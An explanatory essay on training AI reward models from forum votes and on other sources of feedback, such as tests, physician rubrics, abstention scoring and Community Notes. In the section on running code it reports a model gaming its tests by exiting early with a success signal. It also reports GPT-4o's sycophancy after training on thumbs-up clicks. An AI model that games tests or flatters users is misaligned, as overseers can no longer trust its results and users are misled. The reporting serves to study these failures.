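Developers normally pay people to compare answers for training a reward model. Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit provide millions of comparisons that users made for free. But a reward model trained on votes learns to predict which answers voters like, and voters often miss errors that don't show up when they try an answer.

### From two scores to a training example

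The developer takes a question with at least two answers, picks two with different scores and labels the higher-scored one as preferred. The reward model reads the question with answer A and produces a number, *r*(A), then does the same for answer B. The difference between the two numbers gives a predicted probability that people prefer A:

*P*(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

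Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labelled preference. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

| Reward of the preferred answer minus reward of the other | Probability given to the label | Loss |
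|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.5 | 18% | 1.70 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 higher than the other, and more than eight times as large when it scores the preferred answer 1.5 lower. The gradient on the two rewards is also about 4.5 times as large when the model ranks the pair wrongly, because the gradient is proportional to the probability the model gave to the less preferred answer (82% against 18%).

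Over many similar pairs, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers settles where the predicted probability that voters prefer one answer matches how often they do. If voters prefer one kind of answer in 60% of comparable pairs, the gap is about log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

### When the insecure answer has more votes

Suppose a Java programmer asks how to get rid of a certificate error. Answer A switches off the certificate check and has a score of 40. Answer B configures the app to trust one company certificate and has a score of 12. Because A has the higher score, it is labeled as the answer people prefer.

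If the reward model initially gives B a reward of 2.0 and A a reward of 0.5, it gives the label a probability of 18%, and the loss is 1.70. Training will raise A's reward and lower B's, even though the model had ranked the safer answer higher. A comment under A might explain the danger, but the two main projects that trained on Stack Exchange votes used only the questions, the answers and the scores.

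One such pair hardly matters among millions, so the harm depends on how common they are. Chen and colleagues' finding that insecure answers had a higher average score does not tell us, because their averages mix answers to different questions, while each training pair comes from a single question. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

| Question | Scores of secure answers | Scores of insecure answers |
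|---|---|---|
| Popular question | 30 | 28, 26 |
| Obscure question | 4, 3 | 1 |
| Average of all answers | 12.3 | 18.3 |

The insecure answers have a much higher average score, but the secure answer has the higher score in all four possible pairs of a secure and an insecure answer to the same question. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to favour secure code.

Votes can't train a reward model to penalize an error that every answer in a thread shares. The answers to the byte-count question, for example, all had the same bug, so no comparison between them could mark it as a fault. Questions with only one answer produce no pairs to compare.

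The errors in the data also depend on when the developer copied the forum. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the older study of Python answers, they found that the number of snippets with insecure connections had fallen from 624 to 276, but the number open to code injection had risen from 2,319 to 5,734. In code injection, an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's commands.

### The first large experiment

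The idea of training on forum votes at this scale comes from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) collected 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. They added 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, each a passage before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism. The model learned first from these pairs and then from a much smaller set of comparisons made for a particular task. They did not intend the pairs to replace human raters.

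Each Stack Exchange answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. Two answers with the same score could not form a training pair.

Under this rule, accepting an answer raises its score about as much as doubling its upvotes. In the certificate example, A scores 5 with 40 votes and B scores 4 with 12, so A is still preferred. If the asker had accepted B, both answers would score 5 and the misleading pair would disappear. Acceptance would help only when the asker saw the danger that voters had missed. This is probably rare, since askers accepted insecure answers about as often as secure ones.

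Training on forum pairs before task-specific pairs made the later training more efficient. With only 500 task-specific pairs, it clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not for smaller ones. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. The tests covered summaries, common-sense completions and moral judgements, so they don't show whether forum votes helped a model recognise a correct technical answer.

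When the reward model learned from the forum preferences alone, it eventually did worse on the later task than a model that had skipped the forum data. Askell and colleagues suspected that it had picked up trivial features such as length and the frequency of certain words. The problem went away when they also trained the model to predict the text of the preferred answers.

They also found that replacing the ranking with plain labels of "good" and "bad" improved the model's performance by about 5 percentage points with 500 task-specific pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They attribute this to the model having to unlearn part of a popularity ranking when the next task ranks things differently. If so, later training can correct what a model has learned from votes, but presumably only on matters that the later data cover.

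### WorldPM

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, studied whether a reward model keeps improving as it learns from more votes. They took each answer's score, counted acceptance as one extra upvote, and randomly picked two answers with different totals. Under this rule, acceptance would have raised B's total in the certificate example only from 12 to 13, and A would still have counted as the better answer.

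They first compared three sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. Then they tested whether it gave the better of two answers the higher reward. Guessing would score about 50% on both tests in this table:

| Source of the votes | RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) | Telling correct from incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 62.1% |
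| Reddit | 77.0% | 59.4% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 57.7% |

Stack Exchange was clearly the best source, and pairs from its mathematics site alone did almost as well on RewardBench (83.3%). The second column covers questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, programming and similar subjects. Even the Stack Exchange model chose the correct answer to these only 62% of the time. ArmoRM, a published reward model of similar size, scored 64.3%, so the weakness isn't particular to votes.

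Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to remove Quora pairs in which it gave the lower-voted answer the higher reward. Training on the remaining pairs raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, slightly above the unfiltered Stack Exchange result. The same filter added only half a point for Stack Exchange, perhaps because its users and moderators had already removed more of the poor answers.

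They then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. The effect of more votes depended on the kind of test:

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors and off-topic answers | Loss fell | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Questions with known answers | No improvement | Fell on some, rose on others | Loss fell |
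| Subjective preference | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The first row is the best evidence that votes can teach a model to recognise errors. The tests contained answers into which researchers had inserted false facts, and well-written answers that did not address the question. Votes also helped as a first stage of training. In one of these tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 expert comparisons caught 64% of the flawed answers, but 82% if it had trained on forum votes first. The advantage disappeared with the largest model and 800,000 comparisons (83% without votes and 82% with them), so votes seem most useful to a developer who has little other data.

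In one published case, the task was to prove or disprove that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. A visitor to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, preferred a false proof to a valid counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). The WorldPM model scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which corresponds to a 93% probability that the counterexample is better. Wang and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model judges answers better than a visitor does.

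For subjective preference, the correct choice was whatever Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 had preferred. The researchers attribute part of the lack of progress to length and formatting, which influenced the Arena visitors and GPT-4 but had less and less influence on the WorldPM models. After they adjusted for both, the largest model mostly did better than the 7-billion-parameter one. But more training data still didn't help, and they have no firm explanation.

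WorldPM was also the starting point for a reward model in Alibaba's own training process. The resulting language model scored 64.5 instead of 56.6 on an in-house programming test and 78.1 instead of 73.5 on creative writing. A model judged the answers in these tests, so the scores are better evidence that the answers became more appealing than that they contained fewer errors. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) has since applied the same approach to research papers, using citations in place of votes, and calls this learning from "community feedback".

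### Large and small leads

One might expect a lead of 50 votes to be a much better lesson than a lead of one. Wang and colleagues tested this by training separate models on pairs with different leads:

| Lead of the preferred answer | RewardBench | Telling correct from incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 votes | 79.9% | 59.4% |
| 3–5 votes | 84.2% | 59.5% |
| 6–10 votes | 85.5% | 59.3% |
| 11 or more | 85.2% | 60.5% |

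The paper's conclusion that the size of the vote lead doesn't matter is slightly too strong, since reward models trained on the smallest leads scored about five points lower on RewardBench. But for recognising correct answers, a lead of 11 or more was barely better than a lead of one or two. We would expect this if later votes partly copy earlier ones. Large leads also come mostly from popular questions, so differences in subject could have affected the result.

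Discarding the size of a preference can make a reward model worse. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ratings such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and found that using the strength of the preference worked as well as or better than existing methods. But their raters stated how strong each preference was. On a forum, an answer can lead by 200 votes because a million people visited the page, rather than because voters strongly preferred it.

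### Longer answers

Voters tend to favour longer answers, so a reward model can predict many votes from length alone. Wang and colleagues found this early in training, when their model predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time if they preferred the longer answer and 57% if they preferred the shorter one.

A model that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100% when the preferred answer was longer and 0% when it was shorter, so even at this stage the reward model had learned something besides length. As training continued, its accuracy stayed about the same in the first case and rose steadily in the second, which narrowed the gap. Larger models also depended less on length.

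In many of the training pairs, voters scored the shorter reply higher. In one, someone asked whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. A short reply explained that everything with mass has gravity, and voters gave it a score of 4. A reply several times as long discussed how planets and moons slow each other's rotation, recommended a book by Isaac Asimov and got a score of 0. A reward model that favored longer replies would get this pair wrong, and training would push it to use a better criterion than length.

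Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the same problem with 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried several ways to make the reward model less dependent on length:

| Method | Agreement with voters | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.6% | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 70% | 0.55 |
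| Reward model trained on length-balanced pairs | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| Reward model with extra mismatched answers | 72.6% | 0.37 |

The ordinary reward model matched voters' choices only about ten percentage points more often than the rule of choosing the longer answer. For the third row, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. For the last row, they added pairs in which the worse answer came from a different question, to train the model to favor relevant answers.

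The length-balanced reward model predicted votes less accurately but produced a better chatbot. Training a language model with the ordinary reward model lengthened its answers from 203 to 257 tokens on average. Training with the balanced one shortened them to 148 tokens, and simulated raters (language models from OpenAI) preferred them 57% of the time. These raters may be biased towards long answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones more convincing. Predicting votes well is therefore not a good enough reason to choose a reward model, since some of what it predicts is voters' preference for long answers.

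Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, up to a target. The simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 59% of the time, compared with 58% when the ordinary reward model was used. Still, length mattered least on Stack Exchange among their three datasets. About half of the increase in reward there came from something other than length, compared with 2% on a dataset of human comparisons of answers to general questions. The difference may be partly because the Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length and could not grow much.

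The two studies' results are reasonably consistent, because Singhal and colleagues used less than 1% as many pairs as WorldPM, and WorldPM relied on length most heavily early in training. More votes can correct this reliance because voters sometimes prefer the shorter answer, as they did in about 40% of Singhal and colleagues' pairs. More votes may not correct a preference for insecure code, because voters may rarely vote against it.

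### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that voters who noticed everything would prefer the secure answer in 90% of comparable pairs. The reward model would learn a score gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in favour of secure code. If careless clicking then reverses a random quarter of the labels, the secure answer wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the pairs, and the gap shrinks to 0.85. The model still ranks the secure answer first, and with more pairs it will do so more reliably.

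If voters can't see the security flaw and the insecure answer is easier to use, they might prefer it to the secure one in 60% of pairs. The reward model then learns to score the insecure answer 0.41 higher. More pairs of the same kind can make the estimate of this gap more accurate, but they won't reverse it.

*ABC-Align* (2026) uses a simple simulation to compare random and systematic error. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features of an answer. Ordinary annotators use the right weights, but each comparison has its own random error. A biased teacher makes no random errors but uses slightly wrong weights. If one feature were "makes the error message disappear" and the teacher gave it too much weight, all the teacher's mistakes would favor answers with that feature.

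Whether a reward model learns a bias also depends on its input. Voters favour answers near the top of the page, but the model receives only an answer's text, not its position. Votes that an answer got from its position are therefore mostly random relative to the text, unless early answers also tend to be written differently. The model can learn voter biases about length, or about a line that switches off the certificate check, because both appear in the text.

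Small systematic errors can grow in the next stage of training, when a language model is trained to get high rewards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which the condition raters are in when they judge moves the probability of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. The gap in reward is only 0.12, but it pushes the model towards writing the favoured kind of answer nearly every time, rather than 53% of the time.

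Developers limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose the original model writes the favoured kind of answer half the time. With the penalty strength that Singhal and colleagues used (0.04), a reward difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/0.04), or about 20, at the theoretical optimum, so the model would write it about 95% of the time. Training may stop before that point, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also warns that this stage amplifies the reward model's errors instead of suppressing them.

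### Attempts to correct the labels

Random errors in preference labels are also spread unevenly. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people rarely disagree when one answer breaks an explicit instruction, but often do when two reasonable answers make different trade-offs. They show mathematically that training on such labels gives a biased estimate of how well the reward model matches true preferences, and that the most unreliable examples contribute most to the bias.

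A developer generally can't find users' error rates by studying the votes alone, because different error rates can produce the same votes. For example, users would approve of 60% of the answers of a certain kind if 60% were good and they judged every answer correctly, but also if none were good and they misjudged 60% of them.

Pan and colleagues add a small set of labels that experts have checked, use it to estimate how unreliable each of the other labels is, and correct the loss to match. This improved their reward models. However, the method assumes that the share of good answers that users reject and the share of bad answers that they approve add up to less than 100%. If users rejected 60% of the secure answers to certificate questions and approved 70% of the insecure ones, the total would be 130%, and the method would fail on these questions, whose labels most need correcting.

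Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead learned how much weight to give each training example. They adjusted the weights of about 155,000 comparisons by Arena users so that the resulting reward model did well on 6,796 trusted comparisons in science, mathematics and programming. This cut the loss on new questions of that kind by 15%, to 0.578. The loss without the weights must have been about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 a model would get by giving each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. The model had only half a billion parameters, so a larger one would probably have a lower loss even without the weights.

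A weight can't be negative in this method, so it can't reverse a misleading pair's label, but it can cancel the pair's effect on training, which is often enough. But if the expert set contains no examples of the flaw, neither method has a basis for discounting votes for answers that have it.

Wang and colleagues doubt that forum votes should be cleaned at all. They trained models only on the pairs their filter had discarded, and these models chose the correct answer 35% to 36% of the time. Random labels would normally have produced about 50%, so the discarded votes seemed to contain a consistent pattern favouring the incorrect answer. The researchers argue that developers should treat such votes as genuine preferences instead of noise.

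This experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The filter kept only the pairs whose labels disagreed with an existing reward model, so even if the votes had been random, a model trained on the remaining pairs would have learned the opposite of what the existing model had learned. The argument also makes more sense for matters of taste than for a certificate check, where the popular choice can be wrong.

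### Whether hidden errors carry over

Nobody appears to have tested whether reward models trained on votes inherit the errors that voters miss. WorldPM's planted errors were false facts and irrelevant answers, which an attentive reader could notice. Its programming tests mostly checked whether code worked, so code that accepts any certificate could pass them. Its safety tests covered harmful requests, not insecure code.

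The reward model will probably inherit some of the voters' security mistakes, because the loss rewards it for predicting a vote for the insecure answer, and the same few lines of code recur in many threads, which makes them easy to learn. But a large language model has already been trained on a lot of text about security before it sees any votes, and secure answers may win most of the pairs on other questions. Security pairs are also a small part of the 15 million. I expect the model to favor a few popular mistakes rather than insecure code in general.

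A direct test would not be very expensive. Researchers could write pairs of answers to the same question, matched in length and style, in which one answer is sound and the other has a single fault. Some of the faulty code would crash at once, some would fail only on rare input, and some would run correctly but contain a security hole. The researchers would measure how often a reward model gives the sound answer the higher reward, before any training on votes and after training on 1 million, 5 million and 15 million pairs ranked by votes.

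If the model learns to miss the errors that voters miss, extra votes should make it better at recognising code that crashes, but little better, or even worse, at recognising insecure code. Without the measurement before training, researchers could not distinguish a model that had never recognised certificate errors from one that had learned from votes to ignore them. They could also repeat the test after a round of training on expert labels, half of them with security examples, to see how much expert labelling it takes to correct an error learned from votes.

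## Other training feedback as public forums shrink

Training a reward model on forum votes requires people to ask, answer and vote. Most of the people who did this on Stack Overflow have stopped, so model developers will increasingly need other ways to find out which answers are wrong.

### How far Stack Overflow has fallen

The Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public copy of the network's database, lets anyone count the questions posted each month. Three news sites published such counts in 2026: PPC Land in early August (*Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*), Huxiu in mid-August (*Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少*) and KIberblick at the end of October (*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*).

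| New questions in | PPC Land | Huxiu | KIberblick |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | about 207,000 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,935 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 3,312 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,072 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,304 | 1,175 |

The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, which probably explains why the July count kept shrinking. It is unclear why the newest counts for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher than the older ones, since deletion can't explain an increase. But these differences are small compared with the fall of about 99%. In September 2026 the site received 969 questions, fewer than in any month since July 2008, when a small group was still testing it privately.

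By November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the monthly count had already dropped 47% in almost nine years, to 109,120, a decline of about 0.6% a month. From then until September 2026 it fell by about 10% a month, halving roughly every seven months. At the older rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, and even at the steeper rate of 2020 to 2022 it would have received about 58,000.

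ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the change of pace. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no similar decline on Reddit, so people had not simply lost interest in forums. However, *Questions Humans Still Ask* (Poleg) warns against blaming AI for the whole fall after 2022, because moderators went on strike in 2023 and the site then changed its policy on AI-generated content. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) examines that strike as a conflict between the community and the company.

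Stack Overflow had also been hard on beginners for years. In a 2022 study that Huxiu cites, 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response, or received a negative score without explanation. People who dislike a forum will leave much faster once they can ask elsewhere, so the effects of this treatment and of language models are difficult to separate.

### Which questions and which people

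Easy questions declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from about 15% to 53.8%.

These are shares of a much smaller total. If they held for the whole site, basic questions fell from about 37,000 a month to fewer than 300, and advanced ones also fell, from about 16,000 to around 2,000. Han and colleagues found that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in subjects on which the site already had plenty of material, which should limit the damage to future training data.

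Reports that experts are leaving come from *When Effort Stops Signalling*, a 2026 working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. After 2022, users with high reputation left at an increasing rate, approaching the rate of less established users, who had always been more likely to leave. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reports that the best contributors are leaving "in droves", which is a stronger claim than Ching's finding.

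Ching thinks experts leave because a chatbot's answer now looks as good as theirs, so their effort earns less recognition. That may be true of some, but departure rates don't show why people left. Experts who enjoyed answering questions may have left because there were far fewer to answer.

Other studies disagree about who left. Du, Li and colleagues studied seven Stack Exchange communities in 2026, and SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports almost the reverse of Ching's result: on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while committed regulars barely changed. An earlier study, summarised in INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*, found less posting at every level of experience. Part of the disagreement may come from differing definitions, since a user can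 have a high reputation from answers written ten years ago without being a regular today.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, measured changes in users' answers rather than how many users left, with data up to November 2023. After ChatGPT's release, users who mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but the share that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points. Users who had mainly asked questions posted more answers on average, in wording closer to GPT-3.5's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. So in 2023 the established answerers were still supplying answers that people found useful, but the data end too early to show whether they have stayed since.

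The old votes remain available for training, and the archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land. But there are few new votes to cover new software. A training pair needs two answers to the same question, and only about half of questions get that many. September's 969 questions would therefore give fewer than 500 usable threads, while WorldPM trained on about 15 million pairs.

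### Stack Overflow's reply and its survey

Stack Overflow responded on October 29, 2026, with the post "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated", which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. Its head of community argued that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for its disappearance. AI companies train on the site's answers, so a programmer who uses a chatbot may still be reading them indirectly. The company also sells a knowledge system to businesses and has opened a trial of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs share solutions and check one another's.

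This is a reasonable defence of the company and the archive, but it is much less convincing about new knowledge, since old answers can't describe software released later. According to the post, 64% of respondents to the company's latest survey visit the site less often for simple questions, though developers report using it to check answers from AI.

In that survey, Stack Overflow (2026) asked 14,304 people how far they trust the output of AI tools at work:

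| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The company added up the first four rows and announced that over 87% had some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2025 question was how much people trusted AI, while the new answer options included conditions. Someone who trusts an answer only after checking it could reasonably have ticked "distrust" in 2025.

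If nearly half of these people rely on being able to check the answers, they must find many errors that no other user will hear about.

### One user's thumbs-up

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and a developer can train on these clicks much as it would on forum votes. A thumbs-down is useful for errors the user notices immediately, such as code that crashes. But a programmer will probably click thumbs-up if the code makes a certificate error disappear, even if the code is insecure. The programmer is the answer's only reader, so no security specialist will come across it later and object.

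Training on such clicks can make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release was complete.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no separate test of the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

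The checks before release had the same weakness. The new version did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time and released it, a decision it later called wrong. A larger trial would not have helped, because people who enjoy agreement err in the same direction.

### Running the code

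Training can reward a model when its code passes a set of tests, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The tests catch syntax errors, invented functions and much of the faulty logic that Kabir and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's answers, and a confident explanation doesn't affect whether the code passes.

A test catches only the errors its author thought to check for. The byte-count code passes tests of 1,024 bytes and 5 million bytes but fails a test of 999,999. Code that accepts any certificate passes a test that connects to the company's server. To catch the error, somebody has to write a test in which an impostor presents a false certificate and the program must reject it.

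Liu, Xia and colleagues measured this gap in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) by giving the HumanEval exercises about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's share of solved exercises fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly one in seven of the programs that had passed was wrong. The added tests also exposed mistakes in some of HumanEval's own reference solutions. GPT-4 is long out of date, but training that rewards code for passing incomplete tests still rewards the same kind of mistake.

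A model in training may also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that found a way to end the program before all the tests had run, with a signal meaning success. Better test software can block such a trick once somebody has noticed it.

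Tests catch a misread question only if someone who understood the question wrote them. If a model misreads "file upload area" as the act of uploading, it will write tests for uploading, and its code may pass them all. Forum comments could help because many describe a case that the tests should cover. For example, the complaint that code ran forever with more than 100 topics can be turned directly into a test with 101 topics.

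### Rubrics written by physicians

For medical answers, OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the test with criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. The 262 physicians, who had between them practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the highest total it could have earned.

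Suppose a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, as in Hua and colleagues' test. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that need emergency care | 10 | Yes | No |
| Asks about diabetes and regular medicines | 8 | No | No |
| Recommends small sips of fluid | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient it is safe to wait several days | −9 | No | Yes |

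Reply A scores 14 out of 22 (64%), and Reply B scores −5 (−23%). A patient might prefer B because it is short and reassuring. The rubric deducts points for the missing warning and the missing question, which a patient can't easily notice and a general quality rating may hide. HealthBench's seven themes include emergency referral and whether the model asks for information it lacks.

A rubric can omit things just as a test can. If none of the physicians thought of a skipped insulin injection, a reply loses no points for ignoring it. Rubrics with many positive criteria also tend to reward long answers, because they can meet more of the criteria, although criteria about clarity can offset this. The model that grades the replies agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, but physicians often disagreed, so the model could still make many errors.

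Developers can use the score as a training reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using rubrics that language models had written with the help of reference answers. On a set of HealthBench questions, their model scored about 30% higher than one trained on a judge's overall mark. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer, because the test measured much the same thing that the training rewarded.

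### Points for abstaining

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and scoring answers against it. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

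If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model that wants a high score should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model that is 60% sure:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
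| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

OpenAI's summary of the paper shows how much the rule can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but with *t* at 0.5 it would average −0.51 points per question, compared with −0.04 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Nobody had told either model about the penalty, so they might have behaved differently if it had counted.

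This scoring discourages low-confidence guesses, such as an invented link or an uncertain version number, but does less to prevent mistakes made with high confidence. For example, GPT-5.6-sol had such high confidence in both its right and wrong answers about financial documents that it would have answered nearly all of those questions even with *t* at 0.9. In training, the heavy penalty could lower a model's confidence on such questions, but only if the reference answers are right. If a reference answer contained the byte-count bug, the scoring would penalize a model for fixing it.

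The threshold should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do, since a wrong guess about a syntax error wastes a minute but one about a clicking hard drive can destroy the photos on it. In a long answer, a model may have high confidence in four repair steps and low confidence in the fifth. Grading each step separately would handle this, but would require a reference for every step.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

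A hundred votes mean less when voters copy one another or share a blind spot. Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate corrections to posts, was designed for a similar problem. If it simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe the alternative in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title. The software predicts each rating from four parts:

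predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software infers these positions from which users rated the same notes alike, without any information about their politics. It explains ratings by viewpoint where it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. A note appears publicly only if *i*ₙ reaches a threshold, about 0.4 in the published version, which normally requires good ratings from both ends of the scale.

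On a programming forum, the two ends might be people who want the error gone and people who work in security. Suppose 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second rate the two certificate answers:

| Answer | Approval among 90 app programmers | Approval among 10 security specialists | Plain average | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the check | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
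| Trusts one certificate | 70% | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The dangerous answer has the higher plain average, but the safe answer scores higher on the average of the groups. The last column applies the formula to a simplified case, with the groups equally far from the middle of the scale and no adjustment for generous raters. A real fit would probably correct less, because ten specialists have little influence on where the scale lies. The method also finds only the main disagreement in the data. On Stack Overflow that might be between beginners and experienced users, or between fans of rival frameworks, and the method would then miss the disagreement about security.

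The software also only partly solves the problem of voters copying the score they see on the page. Another hundred votes from the same camp add little to *i*ₙ, but if both camps copy the score, the software will count this as real agreement. Hiding the score until after the vote would address copying more directly. If neither camp can see an error, both will approve of it.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed using these ratings as the reward for training language models to write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The models would write notes alongside people, and people would still decide which notes appear. The researchers warn that a model could learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate. This is the same problem as GPT-4o's flattery, though flattering two opposed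 groups at once should be harder than flattering one user.

This kind of agreement is also rare. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared. A forum question with two answers and six votes would provide too little data for the calculation.

### What a forum could record

Forums could make a small number of answers far more useful by recording what happened after people followed them. A forum could ask voters whether they had tried the answer, whether it worked, and with which version or device. For repairs and medical advice, it could ask again a month later, because some problems, such as a damaged battery swelling, take time to appear. People whose repair failed may be more likely to reply, so the forum should ask a random sample of readers instead of waiting for volunteers.

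Downvotes should come with a reason, which voters could pick in seconds from a short menu with choices such as "fails when run", "insecure", "out of date" and "answers a different question". A model developer could then set aside a pair of answers if the popular one has three "insecure" marks, even if 40 people upvoted it. If an edit confirms the complaint, Stack Overflow could also return the reputation point the voter lost by downvoting. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest giving credit for verification and corrections rather than mainly for the accepted answer.

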